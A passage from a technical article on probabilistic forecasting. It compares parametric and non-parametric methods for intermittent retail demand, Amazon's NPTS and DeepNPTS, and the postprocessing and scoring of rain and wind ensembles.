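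The win shows that a fixed family can compete with the best alternatives on low counts, but not how much the family contributed. An earlier negative binomial model with the same kind of smoothing had performed poorly in a test by Kolassa, who suggested that it did so because it left out factors such as the calendar. De Rezende and colleagues added those factors, which change the mean.

Ziel (2021) showed in *M5 Competition Uncertainty* that the contest's sales data were strongly overdispersed and that most popular methods in the contest, including boosted trees, did not address this. De Rezende and colleagues report that the negative binomial was the best single distribution family in Ziel's tests at the product-shop level, ahead of six others including the Poisson and the zero-inflated Poisson.

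### A test on 40,000 series

Damato and colleagues compared parametric and non-parametric methods on about 40,000 intermittent series from five datasets. Their own models describe how demand changes over time with a hidden curve, which they model as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth curves. The Gaussian assumption applies only to this curve. Given the curve, demand follows either a negative binomial or a Tweedie distribution. The models use 50,000 draws to produce the forecast.

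The competing non-parametric methods were the empirical quantiles of all past demand, Willemain's bootstrap and a conformal method. The competing parametric method, iETS, smooths the probability and size of demand separately and models positive demand with a gamma distribution. The table shows the pinball loss at the 99% level, divided by the loss of the empirical quantiles on the training data.

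| Dataset | Past values per series | Empirical quantiles | Willemain's bootstrap | Conformal | iETS | Negative binomial process | Tweedie process |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walmart (M5) | 1,941 days | 1.25 | 1.40 | 1.69 | 3.23 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| Online shop | 333 days | 3.02 | 2.98 | 4.09 | 4.30 | 3.22 | 2.98 |
| Car parts (Auto) | 18 months | 4.32 | 2.57 | 7.51 | 3.16 | 2.45 | 2.56 |
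| Car parts (Carparts) | 45 months | 1.86 | 1.99 | 3.72 | 3.11 | 1.65 | 1.56 |
| Royal Air Force parts | 72 months | 2.12 | 2.21 | 3.79 | 3.72 | 2.21 | 2.09 |

Performance varies more among the parametric methods than between the best parametric and the best non-parametric method. iETS performed worse than the empirical quantiles on four of the five datasets, so using a parametric family is not an advantage in itself.

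The parametric processes had their clearest lead over the empirical quantiles on the 18-month series, which had the shortest history. Eighteen past values are too few to estimate a 99% quantile from the largest one. The bootstrap also did much better than the empirical quantiles there, because jittering can produce larger orders than any in the record. It did worse than the empirical quantiles on the long Walmart series at every level from 80% up, and the jitter's upward bias is a likely reason. Damato and colleagues say the conformal method did poorly because it is unsuited to counts. It also needs at least 99 past errors to give a finite 99% bound, and the 18-month series had too few.

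Most of the gain on Walmart's sales seems to come from following demand over time. At the 90% level, the loss fell from 1.57 for the empirical quantiles to 1.29 for the negative binomial process, and only slightly further, to 1.26, for the Tweedie process. At the 95% level, the empirical quantiles and the Tweedie process both had correct coverage, but the Tweedie process had a loss of 1.16 and the empirical quantiles 1.39, so the Tweedie quantiles must have adapted better to each period. On the air force parts, where the median series had no demand in 90% of months, there was little change to follow, and the empirical quantiles did about as well as the processes.

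Comparing the two processes shows the effect of the distribution family, because they are otherwise nearly the same. At the 99% level, the Tweedie's loss was 5% to 7% lower on three datasets, equal on one and 4% higher on another. A badly shaped distribution raises the loss more. Many forecasters train their models with the "Tweedie loss", a simplified formula that drops part of the density and fixes the dispersion φ at 1. Damato and colleagues found that this simplification shortens the distribution's tail, and on Walmart's sales it raised the 99% loss from 1.16 to 1.37.

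None of these comparisons pairs the Gaussian process with a free distribution of demand, which would directly test whether dropping the parametric family helps. The simulations by McCabe and colleagues come closest because they vary only the arrival distribution, and in them the free shape did better only with several hundred observations or more. Few spare parts have that many. For most of them, the evidence favours a family that allows for overdispersion. A shop with years of daily sales has enough data to let the shape vary, but it may gain more from a better forecast of the mean.

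## Forecasting by sampling past values: Amazon's experiments on six datasets

Amazon's retail business has long used a forecaster that draws its forecasts directly from a series' past values. Minimize Regret's *(Deep) Non-Parametric Time Series Forecaster* (2024) quotes Tim Januschowski, who worked on the method at Amazon, as saying that Jan Gasthaus invented it about a decade earlier and Valentin Flunkert added seasonality. As far as Januschowski knew, Amazon was still running it after switching off the systems around it. In *Deep Non-Parametric Time Series Forecaster* (2023), Rangapuram, Gasthaus and colleagues described the method, added a neural version and tested both against Gaussian and neural models. They wanted a forecaster that a company could fall back on when other models fail numerically.

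### Drawing past dates at random

The non-parametric time series forecaster (NPTS) picks a past date at random and takes the value on that date as a forecast for the next one. Repeating this, say, 100 times gives a sample from the forecast distribution. The main modelling choice is how likely each date is. The standard version favours recent dates:

p(t) ∝ exp(−λ(T − t)),

where T is the date to forecast, t is a past date, and a larger λ gives more weight to the recent past.

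Suppose a shop has six days of sales for a product and sets λ to 0.69, which makes each day half as likely to be sampled as the day after it.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Units sold | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Chance of drawing this day | 1.6% | 3.2% | 6.3% | 12.7% | 25.4% | 50.8% |

Adding the probabilities of past days with equal sales gives the forecast for day 7, which is a 71% chance of no sales, a 3% chance of two units and a 25% chance of three. The 90% quantile is 3. A Gaussian with the same mean (0.83) and standard deviation (1.32) would put 27% of its probability on negative sales.

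To forecast day 8, NPTS treats the draw for day 7 as an observation, drops day 1 from the window and draws again. The chance of drawing a 3 is 63% if the first draw was 3, but only 13% if it was 0. The weights therefore produce runs of busy days in the simulated paths, even though a day without sales followed each of the two sales in the record.

Seasonal NPTS replaces distance in time with distance between calendar features, such as the hour of the day or the day of the week. If the feature is the hour, numbered from 0 to 23, and λ is 1, a forecast for noon takes 46% of its draws from past noons and 17% each from 11:00 and 13:00, regardless of how old the observations are.

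With λ = 0, all dates in the window are equally likely, which gives the climatological forecast. This is the same pooled distribution that hid the difference between calm and turbulent days in the opening section. *GluonTS* (2019), which describes Amazon's open-source forecasting library, notes that a very large λ gives the naive forecast, which repeats the last value. For any λ, the mean of the forecast is a weighted average of past values, as in an autoregression.

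Weighting recent observations heavily leaves few with which to estimate the distribution's shape. In the sales example, the forecast is about as precise as one from three equally weighted days. Even λ = 0.1 is equivalent to only about 20 such days, far too few to estimate a 99% quantile.

### Learning the weights

DeepNPTS also draws from past values, but a neural network sets the probabilities. The network receives the values in a window of recent dates, with features such as the hour, and outputs one probability for each date in the window. All series in a dataset share one network, so it can learn from thousands of series which dates are informative. Rangapuram and colleagues slide the window along each series to create more training examples.

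They train the network with what they call the ranked probability score. In its usual form, this score is proper and replaces the integral in the CRPS formula with a sum over the distinct values in the window.

The paper's formula instead adds up pinball losses, using each distinct past value as a quantile forecast at the level the forecast distribution gives it. This sum is not a proper score. Suppose the window contains only the values 0 and 10, and the true chance of a 10 is 30%. The usual score is lowest on average when the forecast gives 10 a probability of 30%. The paper's sum is zero when the outcome is 0, and ten times the forecast probability of 0 when the outcome is 10. A network could therefore reduce its loss to zero by always forecasting 10 with certainty.

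In general, the paper's formula rewards putting all the probability on the smallest window value above the mean. Weighting each pinball loss by the probability of its value, and using the midpoint of the levels that the value covers, would give exactly half the CRPS. If the code follows the paper's formula, training should push DeepNPTS towards forecasts that are too narrow. Rangapuram and colleagues chose the network's settings by quantile loss on held-out data, which would have limited this effect.

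### Results on six datasets

The datasets contain the hourly electricity use of 370 customers, daily exchange rates for eight currencies, the hourly output of 137 solar stations in Alabama, half-hourly counts of taxi rides at 1,214 New York locations, the hourly occupancy of 963 San Francisco car lanes, and daily views of 2,000 Wikipedia pages. In rolling-window tests, each method made seven successive one-day forecasts for the hourly data and five 30-day forecasts for exchange rates and Wikipedia. The solar test therefore covers only one week of weather.

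The score is the pinball loss averaged over 19 levels from 5% to 95%, which approximates the CRPS up to a constant factor. Lower is better, and scores are comparable only within a column.

| Method | Electricity | Exchange rates | Solar | Taxi | Traffic | Wikipedia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seasonal naive | 0.070 | 0.011 | 0.605 | 0.507 | 0.251 | 0.404 |
| STL-AR | 0.059 | 0.008 | 0.527 | 0.351 | 0.225 | 0.540 |
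| AutoETS | 0.118 | 0.007 | 1.717 | 0.572 | 0.359 | 0.664 |
| AutoARIMA | 0.059 | 0.008 | 1.161 | 0.473 | 0.268 | 0.477 |
| DeepAR | 0.056 | 0.009 | 0.426 | 0.289 | 0.117 | 0.226 |
| Spline quantile network | 0.056 | 0.009 | 0.390 | 0.283 | 0.113 | 0.235 |
| Climatological | 0.230 | 0.026 | 0.805 | 0.473 | 0.403 | 0.291 |
| NPTS | 0.230 | 0.021 | 0.802 | 0.473 | 0.403 | 0.277 |
| Seasonal NPTS | 0.060 | 0.020 | 0.790 | 0.474 | 0.173 | 0.269 |
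| DeepNPTS | 0.059 | 0.009 | 0.447 | 0.413 | 0.163 | 0.232 |

Seasonal naive repeats the value from one season earlier. For each series, AutoETS chooses an exponential smoothing model and AutoARIMA chooses an ARIMA model, both usually with Gaussian errors. STL-AR removes the seasonal pattern, fits an autoregression to the rest and adds the latest seasonal pattern back.

DeepAR is a recurrent neural network, which reads a series one step at a time. At each step it outputs the parameters of a distribution, and it generates paths by drawing a value from that distribution and using it as input to the next step. The spline quantile network builds on DeepAR but outputs a flexible quantile function instead of the parameters of a fixed family of distributions. The function is made of spline pieces that can only rise, and the network sets their slopes and where they join.

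Rangapuram and colleagues emphasise the large gap between DeepNPTS and the classical models on solar output, traffic and Wikipedia. They call these datasets difficult because solar output has many zeros, lane occupancy lies between 0 and 1, and page views are whole numbers. But DeepAR scored at least as well as DeepNPTS on all six datasets. On taxi rides and traffic, DeepNPTS's loss was about 40% higher than DeepAR's.

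The recency weights made almost no difference. NPTS and the climatological forecast have the same score to three decimals on electricity, taxi and traffic. The smallest λ in the tuning grid was 0.1. If λ applied per time step, even that value would make the average draw only about ten steps old, and the scores should differ clearly. The software presumably measured distance on a more compressed scale, in which case we can learn little from the tests about NPTS with strong recency weights.

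### Shape or seasonality?

The Gaussian shape alone cannot explain why the classical models score so poorly on the solar data. In the earlier example of exponential outcomes, which are strongly skewed, a Gaussian with the right mean and standard deviation has an expected CRPS only about 5% higher than that of the correct forecast.

The variance of solar output also changes with the hour. Suppose output is zero for half of all hours and Gaussian for the rest. A forecaster who knows the mean for every hour but uses one standard deviation throughout has a CRPS 32% above the lowest achievable. This effect is too small to explain why AutoETS had 2.8 times the loss of the seasonal naive forecast, so its forecasts must have been centred in the wrong place or far too wide.

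Missing the daily cycle could cause both problems. Without a seasonal term, exponential smoothing that starts at midnight forecasts no output for the following noon. It also treats every sunrise and sunset as a random shock, which widens its intervals. One cannot tell from the scores which model AutoETS selected, but STL-AR, which removes the cycle first, scored 0.527 with the same kind of errors. That is less than a third of AutoETS's loss and well below the 0.790 to 0.805 of the simple NPTS variants.

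The simple NPTS variants seem to have missed the daily cycle too. If past days were independent, drawing from all past values at the same hour would have about half the loss of seasonal naive, which repeats yesterday's value. But seasonal NPTS had a higher loss than seasonal naive and barely improved on plain NPTS, so its weights were probably not concentrated on the right hours. On electricity, where the seasonal weights did work, they cut the loss from 0.230 to 0.060. Both versions sample past values without assuming a distribution family, so this difference comes entirely from how they weight past times.

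By contrast, NPTS forecasts exchange rates poorly, because tomorrow's rate is usually close to today's, while NPTS draws rates from months or years ago. Its variants scored between 0.020 and 0.026, compared with 0.007 for exponential smoothing, which follows the current level. DeepNPTS reached 0.009 by learning better weights.

The Wikipedia data provide better evidence against the Gaussian. These series have little seasonality, and even the climatological forecast scored 0.291, compared with 0.477 for AutoARIMA. Page views jump when a topic is in the news, and a few jumps can inflate a Gaussian's variance. They can also distort the mean, so the Gaussian's shape is again not the only possible cause of AutoARIMA's worse score. DeepAR did better still, at 0.226, despite using a parametric distribution.

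Comparing DeepAR with the spline quantile network comes closest to isolating the effect of distribution shape, because the two models share most of their design. The spline network's loss was 8% lower than DeepAR's on solar output, 3% lower on traffic and 2% lower on taxi rides. The two scored equally on electricity and exchange rates. On Wikipedia the spline network's loss was 4% higher, which is within the variation between training runs. Rangapuram and colleagues report that DeepAR used a Student-t distribution on at least the traffic data, so the gain over a Gaussian might have been larger.

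A clean test of the Gaussian would change only the forecast distribution, but Rangapuram and colleagues report no such comparison. One could use the weights from DeepNPTS to compute the weighted mean and standard deviation of the past values, forecast a Gaussian with that mean and standard deviation, and compare its score with that of the original draws. Or one could train the same network on the same series with Gaussian, Student-t and spline outputs.

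### Calibration, and a retest in 2026

Rangapuram and colleagues also checked calibration at each quantile on the traffic data. DeepNPTS was the best calibrated, ahead of the seasonal NPTS variants and the spline network, and DeepAR was the worst. Yet DeepAR had a much lower loss than DeepNPTS, so its forecasts must have been considerably sharper.

Manokhin (2026), in *Training-Free Probabilistic Time-Series Forecasting with Conformal Seasonal Pools*, retested these methods on ten series from each of the six datasets, along with a new method, conformal seasonal pools, which needs no training. For most series, half of the new method's draws are past values from the same point in the season, and the other half add a past error to the seasonal naive forecast. The table gives each method's coverage for 95% intervals and its average CRPS rank among the six methods tested.

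| Method | Coverage | Average rank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NPTS | 95% | 4.35 |
| Seasonal NPTS | 91% | 3.23 |
| DeepNPTS | 66% | 3.60 |
| Conformal seasonal pools | 89% | 3.03 |

The intervals from NPTS covered 95% of outcomes but were so wide that it ranked last. Those from DeepNPTS missed a third of outcomes, and in the worst tenth of forecast windows they covered at most 3%.

Manokhin's setup put DeepNPTS at a disadvantage, though. Manokhin trained a separate, untuned network for each series, so no network could learn from the other series. The window was also only four times as long as the forecast, compared with 28 times in most of the original experiments. For a one-day forecast of hourly data, this leaves four past values at the same hour instead of 28. A new value falls within the range of four comparable values only 60% of the time, compared with 93% for 28 values. The short window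 could therefore explain most of the poor coverage, even if the training loss is sound.

The retest also shows that an average quantile loss can easily miss such failures. DeepNPTS had the lowest average loss of all six methods over quantile levels from 10% to 90%, despite having the worst coverage. The original experiments went only slightly further into the tails, to 5% and 95%.

*Report the Floor* (Manokhin, 2026) later compared NPTS with an even simpler method on 2,217 series, using a score that penalises both wide intervals and misses. The simpler method uses the last value as its forecast and sets the interval's width from the sizes of past one-step changes. Its one-step-ahead 95% intervals scored better than those of NPTS with strong recency weights on 73% of series, and better than those of seasonal NPTS on 64%. Neither method assumes a distribution family, so the advantage probably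 comes from centring the forecast on the latest value.

Over horizons of 24 to 30 steps on the six original datasets, the order reversed, and Seasonal NPTS had the better average rank. The last value soon goes out of date, and its interval does not widen with the horizon. Seasonal NPTS did particularly well on electricity but again did badly on exchange rates.

### What sampling past values is good for

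NPTS never forecasts negative sales, a fraction of a taxi ride or an occupancy above 100%, because every draw is a value that has already occurred. It also has no likelihood to maximise, which removes a common source of numerical failure. Users can also see which past values a forecast relies on. For one traffic series, DeepNPTS gave the highest probabilities to the latest observation and to the same hour a week earlier. For an electricity customer, it gave high probabilities to the same hour on several successive days.

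The restriction to past values is also the main weakness. As with resampled errors, sampling can't produce a value beyond the observed range, and here this holds at every horizon. For a series with a trend, Rangapuram and colleagues suggest differencing, which means sampling past changes and adding them to the latest value. This lets forecasts reach new highs, but it no longer rules out impossible values. If sales were 3 yesterday and the method draws a past fall of 5, the forecast is −2.

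NPTS remains available in AutoGluon, an open-source machine-learning library. The library's *Forecasting Time Series* guide recommends it for series with many zeros and lists the seasonal version with 100 draws as the default. The recommendation is consistent with the results for air force spare parts, where the empirical quantiles of all past demand, in effect a climatological forecast, did about as well as the parametric models. The solar results suggest more caution when the zeros follow a cycle. Nixtla's *DeepNPTS* documentation describes a version of the neural model that returns only the weighted average of past values, so this version cannot give a forecast distribution.

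NPTS is missing from prominent recent benchmarks. Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) evaluated 21 models on *fev-bench*, a set of 100 forecasting tasks, without including NPTS. *From Tables to Time* (2025) reports results for GIFT-Eval, another large benchmark, where the classical baselines include AutoARIMA, AutoTheta and seasonal naive, but not NPTS. We therefore have little evidence on how NPTS compares with the newest models.

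The *fev-bench* results help explain AutoETS's failure on solar output. Compared with the seasonal naive forecast, AutoETS reduced point forecast error by 2.3% but increased quantile loss by 26.8%. AutoARIMA, which also normally uses Gaussian errors, reduced point forecast error by 11.6% and quantile loss by 21.3%. AutoETS's poor quantile forecasts therefore probably come from badly estimated spreads rather than from their Gaussian shape, and a few tasks with extremely wide intervals could account for most of the increase in loss. DeepAR also failed during training on three of the benchmark's 100 tasks, which supports Amazon's concern about numerical failures.

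## Rain and wind: skewed outcomes and simulated ensembles

Weather services also issue forecasts as samples, but the samples come from a simulation of the atmosphere instead of a record of past values. Small errors in the estimate of today's atmosphere grow during the simulation, faster on some days than on others, and a single run does not show how large they have become. Services therefore run the model many times from slightly different starting states. The set of runs is called an ensemble, and each run is a member. Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, date the first routine use of ensembles to 1992, at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) and its American counterpart.

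ECMWF's physical model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), now produces 50 perturbed forecasts up to 15 days ahead. According to *AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024), the forecasts start from different states, which combine several parallel estimates of the current atmosphere with disturbances that tend to grow quickly. They also include random changes to the model's calculations to represent its imperfections.

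### Rank histograms and ensembles that are too narrow

The ensemble members usually lie too close together. They share one model and therefore its systematic errors. Each member also describes conditions over a grid square several kilometres wide, so the ensemble's spread leaves out the variation within the square, which affects what a weather station measures at a single point.

A rank histogram reveals the problem. For each forecast, the forecaster records the observation's rank among the K sorted members, from 1 (below all members) to K + 1 (above all members). If the observation and the members come from the same distribution, every rank has probability 1/(K + 1) and the histogram is flat. The rank histogram is the sample-based version of the PIT histogram, so an ensemble that is too narrow again produces a U shape.

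The range of a calibrated 20-member ensemble should contain 19/21, or 90.5%, of observations. If the members are Gaussian with half the correct standard deviation, the range contains only about 63%. *Machine learning methods for postprocessing ensemble forecasts of wind gusts* (Schulz and Lerch, 2021) examined German forecasts in which the range contained 48% of observations, partly because the ensemble was also biased. Temperature forecasts have a milder version of the problem. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) found that the spread of the IFS ensemble was 65% to 70% of its typical error at short lead times and about 88% after five days.

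### Gaussian regression on the ensemble

The standard correction is ensemble model output statistics (EMOS), which Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, in *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics and Minimum CRPS Estimation*, introduced in 2005. It turns members X₁ to Xₘ, with variance S², into the Gaussian forecast

N(a + b₁X₁ + … + bₘXₘ, c + dS²).

The coefficients a and b correct the mean, while c and d correct the variance. If the members are interchangeable, a single coefficient b multiplies their average. Suppose a = −0.5, b = 1, c = 1 and d = 1.5, and the ensemble averages 22°C. The corrected mean is 21.5°C. An ensemble variance of 1 becomes 2.5, and a variance of 4 becomes 7, so the forecast is still less certain on days when the members disagree more. If their disagreement contained no information about the error, the fit would put d near zero and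 use nearly the same variance every day.

Gneiting and colleagues tested the method on two-day forecasts from a five-member ensemble for the Pacific Northwest. They chose the coefficients that minimized the average CRPS over the previous 40 days. Maximum likelihood, which minimizes the log score, made the temperature forecasts too wide. Its 66.7% intervals covered 72.7% of outcomes, compared with 68.6% for the CRPS fit. The log score penalizes large misses so heavily that a few of them widen every forecast.

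The correction can narrow the forecast range as well as widen it. For sea-level pressure, the corrected interval was narrower than the ensemble's range in 28% of cases. In one forecast for Hope Airport in British Columbia, the five members spanned 13.1 millibars, and the corrected interval with the same stated probability spanned 4.6.

A Gaussian suits temperature and pressure because their errors are roughly symmetric and their values are far from any physical limit. Six-hour rainfall is often exactly zero and occasionally very large. A Gaussian assigns zero probability to exactly no rain and some probability to negative rain, and its upper tail is too light. Wind speed is zero less often, but it also cannot be negative and is skewed to the right.

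### Censored and truncated families

Two changes to a Gaussian forecast remove its negative values. Truncation deletes the part of the distribution below zero and scales up the rest, which suits wind. Censoring moves the probability below zero onto zero, which suits rain. A Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 2 has 31% of its probability below zero. Censoring turns this into a 31% chance of no rain and leaves the 99% quantile at 5.65. Truncation assigns no probability to exactly zero and raises the 99% quantile to 5.92.

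Neither change gives rain a long enough tail, so forecasters start from skewed families. Taillardat, Fougères and colleagues (2017), in *Forest-based methods and ensemble model output statistics for rainfall ensemble forecasting*, compare three. The first is a gamma distribution that they shift to the left and censor at zero. Its tail falls roughly exponentially, but heavy rain over a few hours often has a power-law tail. The second is the generalized extreme value distribution (GEV), also censored at zero. Before censoring, its cumulative probability is

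G(y) = exp{−[1 + ξ(y − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)},

which has a power-law upper tail when ξ is positive. The chance of a dry period is G(0), so the same three parameters determine both dry periods and downpours.

The third family, the extended generalized Pareto, has a separate parameter π for the chance of no rain:

P(rain ≤ y) = π + (1 − π) × [1 − (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)]^κ.

The bracketed term grows like y^κ for small amounts, as in a gamma distribution. For large amounts, the tail matches the generalized Pareto distribution used in peaks-over-threshold methods. The forecaster does not have to choose a threshold between small and large amounts.

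Researchers still choose the forecast distribution to suit the variable. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026), for example, uses a Gaussian for temperature and a censored generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution for rain.

### Forests and French rainfall

A quantile regression forest doesn't require a choice of distribution family. Each of its many decision trees repeatedly divides past days into groups by criteria such as whether forecast humidity exceeded 80%. At each step, the algorithm considers a random selection of inputs and picks the division that makes rainfall most similar within each of the two groups. In each tree, today's inputs lead to one final group, and the past days in that group share a weight of 1 equally. The forest then averages each day's weight over all the trees.

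Suppose a forest has only two trees. In the first tree, today's group contains past days with 0, 0, 3 and 8 mm of rain. In the second tree, it contains the first of those dry days and the day with 3 mm. The forecast is then a 50% chance of no rain, a 37.5% chance of 3 mm and a 12.5% chance of 8 mm. Like DeepNPTS in the Amazon experiments, the forest assigns weights to past values and cannot forecast more rain than fell on the wettest day in its record.

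A gradient forest instead divides the days by whether their rainfall exceeds a given quantile, so it can find an input that changes the spread of rainfall but not the mean.

Taillardat and colleagues also fitted an extended generalized Pareto distribution to each forest's forecast. They computed three weighted averages from the forest's forecast distribution and solved for the extended generalized Pareto with the same three values. They set π to the share of dry days in the forest. The fitted formula replaces the whole forecast distribution, although they call the method a tail extension.

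The methods were tested on six-hour rainfall at 87 French stations from 2012 to 2015, using forecasts made about two days ahead by a 35-member ensemble. The parametric regressions used four inputs, including the ensemble mean and the share of members with rain, while the forests used about 60.

| Method | CRPS | Gain over raw ensemble |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw ensemble | 0.469 | |
| Best method based on similar past days | 0.525 | −11.8% |
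| Regression, censored gamma | 0.422 | 10.0% |
| Regression, censored GEV | 0.423 | 9.9% |
| Regression, extended generalized Pareto | 0.429 | 8.6% |
| Quantile regression forest | 0.421 | 10.3% |
| Gradient forest | 0.413 | 11.9% |
| Quantile regression forest with parametric tail | 0.414 | 11.8% |
| Gradient forest with parametric tail | 0.413 | 12.1% |

The standard forest's lead over the censored gamma, 0.001, is smaller than the estimation error of up to 0.006. Using a distribution with no fixed shape and 56 or so extra inputs therefore added almost nothing to the average score. The gradient forest added about two percentage points. Giving the parametric regressions a larger, automatically selected set of inputs did not improve them. Searching for similar past days, another non-parametric method, did worse than the raw ensemble, which Taillardat and colleagues attribute to the short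 record of four years.

The parametric tail made more difference to heavy rain. The hybrid forests distinguished days with totals above 15 mm from other days better than the plain forests did. One likely reason is that a plain forest gives zero probability to every day whose groups contain no such total, while the fitted tail still ranks those days. The comparison uses a curve of hit rates against false-alarm rates, which measures only ranking. Halving every probability would leave the curve unchanged, so it cannot show whether the probabilities of heavy rain are correct.

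### German wind gusts: extra inputs or free shape?

The comparison by Schulz and Lerch shows more clearly what produces the gain, because it uses one distribution family with several sets of inputs. They corrected hourly gust forecasts up to 21 hours ahead at 175 German stations, training on data from 2010 to 2015 and testing on 2016. Three basic methods used only the 20 gust forecasts. The others added forecasts of up to 60 more quantities, including temperature, cloud and sunshine.

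| Method | Shape of the distribution | Inputs | CRPS (m/s) | Coverage of 90.5% interval | Width (m/s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw ensemble | Ensemble | | 1.33 | 47.9% | 2.85 |
| EMOS | Truncated logistic | Gusts | 0.95 | 92.5% | 5.94 |
| Member-by-member | Rescaled ensemble | Gusts | 0.97 | 90.8% | 6.10 |
| Isotonic regression | Free | Gusts | 0.98 | 84.0% | 4.72 |
| Boosted EMOS | Truncated logistic | Many | 0.88 | 91.0% | 5.24 |
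| Quantile regression forest | Free | Many | 0.87 | 91.4% | 5.41 |
| Distributional network | Truncated logistic | Many | 0.84 | 91.5% | 5.05 |
| Bernstein quantile network | Free | Many | 0.84 | 90.4% | 4.94 |
| Histogram network | Free | Many | 0.86 | 90.2% | 5.07 |

The logistic distribution is a symmetric bell curve with somewhat heavier tails than a Gaussian. Isotonic regression assumes only that higher gust forecasts make higher gusts more likely. At each step, boosting adds the input that helps EMOS most.

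The Bernstein network estimates the whole quantile function as a weighted sum of 13 polynomials,

Q(τ) = Σ αₗ × C(12, l) × τˡ(1 − τ)¹²⁻ˡ, for l = 0 to 12,

where C(12, l) is the number of ways to choose l items from 12. The network outputs the weights αₗ in rising order, so the quantiles cannot cross. Training minimizes the pinball loss at 99 levels. At τ = 1 the formula reduces to α₁₂, so every forecast has a finite upper limit, though the limit can lie above any gust in the record.

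Simple EMOS lowers the CRPS by 0.38. Adding inputs by boosting, with the same truncated logistic family, lowers it by another 0.07. The logistic distributional network, which also learns nonlinear relationships and uses information about all stations together, lowers it by a further 0.04. Dropping the fixed family brings no further improvement, as the Bernstein network has the same average score. In tests at individual stations and lead times, the logistic network was significantly better in 47% of cases and the Bernstein network in 43%. With gust inputs only, the two methods without a fixed family did slightly worse than EMOS.

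The comparison doesn't show that a plain Gaussian would do as well, although Schulz and Lerch found only small differences when they tried a truncated Gaussian and a truncated GEV in simple EMOS. Averages can hide poor forecasts of severe gusts. Above 25 m/s, the raw ensemble was no better than a forecast based on past gusts for the same season and hour. All the corrected forecasts were better than that benchmark, but their advantage shrank above 30 m/s, particularly for boosted EMOS and the forest.

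Member-by-member correction shifts and stretches each simulated future, so it preserves how gusts at different places and hours occur together. Scores for single stations cannot measure this advantage. The other methods produce a separate distribution for each place and hour, so a forecaster who needs the chance of gales at several wind farms at once must restore the dependence in an additional step.

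A simple distribution family also did better in a larger, more recent test. Kocsis and Baran corrected wind-speed forecasts at 9,246 stations worldwide from July to November 2025. EMOS with a truncated Gaussian, which has four parameters, beat quantile regression on most measures, especially at short lead times. The quantile regression fitted 50 quantiles, each with three flexible curves, and five months may be too short to estimate so many coefficients. Kocsis and Baran note that non-parametric corrections often do better in other studies.

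### How the number of members affects the CRPS

A small ensemble has a worse CRPS than a large one even if both sample from the correct distribution. The formula in the opening section subtracts half the average distance between two draws. With M members, the usual calculation includes each member's distance from itself, which is always zero, so it subtracts too little. For a perfect ensemble, the expected CRPS is (1 + 1/M) times that of the full distribution, which is 20% higher with five members, 5% with 20 and 2% with 50.

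The fair CRPS leaves out the zero distances:

fair CRPS = (1/M) Σ|xⱼ − y| − [1/(2M(M − 1))] Σ|xⱼ − xₖ|,

where the second sum runs over all pairs of members. For members 0, 0 and 6 and an outcome of 3, the usual CRPS is 1.67 and the fair one is 1.00. The fair score estimates how good the ensemble would be with unlimited members. Size explains little of the German ensemble's poor score, since its members lie so close together that the correction is only about 0.02 out of 1.33.

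Adding members to an ensemble improves its coverage of extremes more than its average score. Going from 50 to 1,000 members raises a perfect ensemble's chance of including a value beyond the 99.9% quantile from 5% to 63%, but improves its expected CRPS by less than 2%.

### Machine-learned ensembles

Large ensembles now take much less computation because a neural network can replace the physical model. The first such networks were trained to minimize squared error, so they forecast a mean, which blurs storms whose position is uncertain. Ensembles of these networks also tended to have too little spread.

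GenCast, from Google DeepMind, is a diffusion model that generates each member from random noise. ECMWF's AIFS-CRPS, the ensemble version of its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System, feeds Gaussian noise into the layers of a network that advances the forecast six hours at a time. Lang and colleagues trained it on reconstructed weather from 1979 to 2017 by generating two or four members and minimizing a loss close to the fair CRPS. With two members, the fair CRPS is zero whenever the outcome lies between them, however far apart they are. Very wide forecasts still score badly because both members often land on the same side of the outcome.

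The training loss mixes 95% fair CRPS with 5% ordinary CRPS because fair CRPS alone has a flaw. If every ensemble member but one equals the outcome, the last member can take any value without penalty.

ECMWF put AIFS ENS into operation on 1 July 2025, alongside its physics-based ensemble (ECMWF, 2025). According to ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS*, a forecast takes less than a minute on a single graphics processor. ECMWF's *Newsletter #185* reports improvements of up to 25% over the physics-based ensemble. When ECMWF compared both ensembles with station measurements, AIFS ENS forecast temperature better at all lead times, but rainfall only in the first half of the forecast period.

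For wind at stations, Kocsis and Baran found the reverse, with the raw physical ensemble substantially better at every lead time. Its finer grid, about 9 km instead of 30 km, may explain part of this. Statistical correction removed most of the difference, and the remaining difference was significant mainly at short lead times.

### The forecaster's dilemma

People often judge forecasts of extremes only by the extremes that happened. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, show that this rewards exaggeration. In their simulation, each outcome is Gaussian with mean μ and variance 2/3, and μ itself has variance 1/3. The perfect forecaster knows μ and the variance. The unconditional forecaster always issues the pooled distribution, a standard Gaussian. The "extremist" knows μ but always adds 2.5 to it.

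| Forecaster | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, highest 5% of outcomes only | Threshold-weighted CRPS, all cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the highest outcomes. Only a third of the variance is predictable, so when the outcome is 2, μ averages 0.67. The perfect forecaster's mean is therefore typically 1.33 too low, and the extremist's is 1.17 too high. High outcomes tend to be cases with large positive surprises, which even the best forecaster could not have foreseen.

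A forecaster who knows about the selection can exploit it. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that false alarms go unpenalized if nobody evaluates the days on which the extreme did not occur. When an otherwise proper score is applied only to outcomes above r, a forecaster does best by putting all the probability above r.

### Threshold-weighted scores

The threshold-weighted CRPS emphasizes extremes without discarding any cases:

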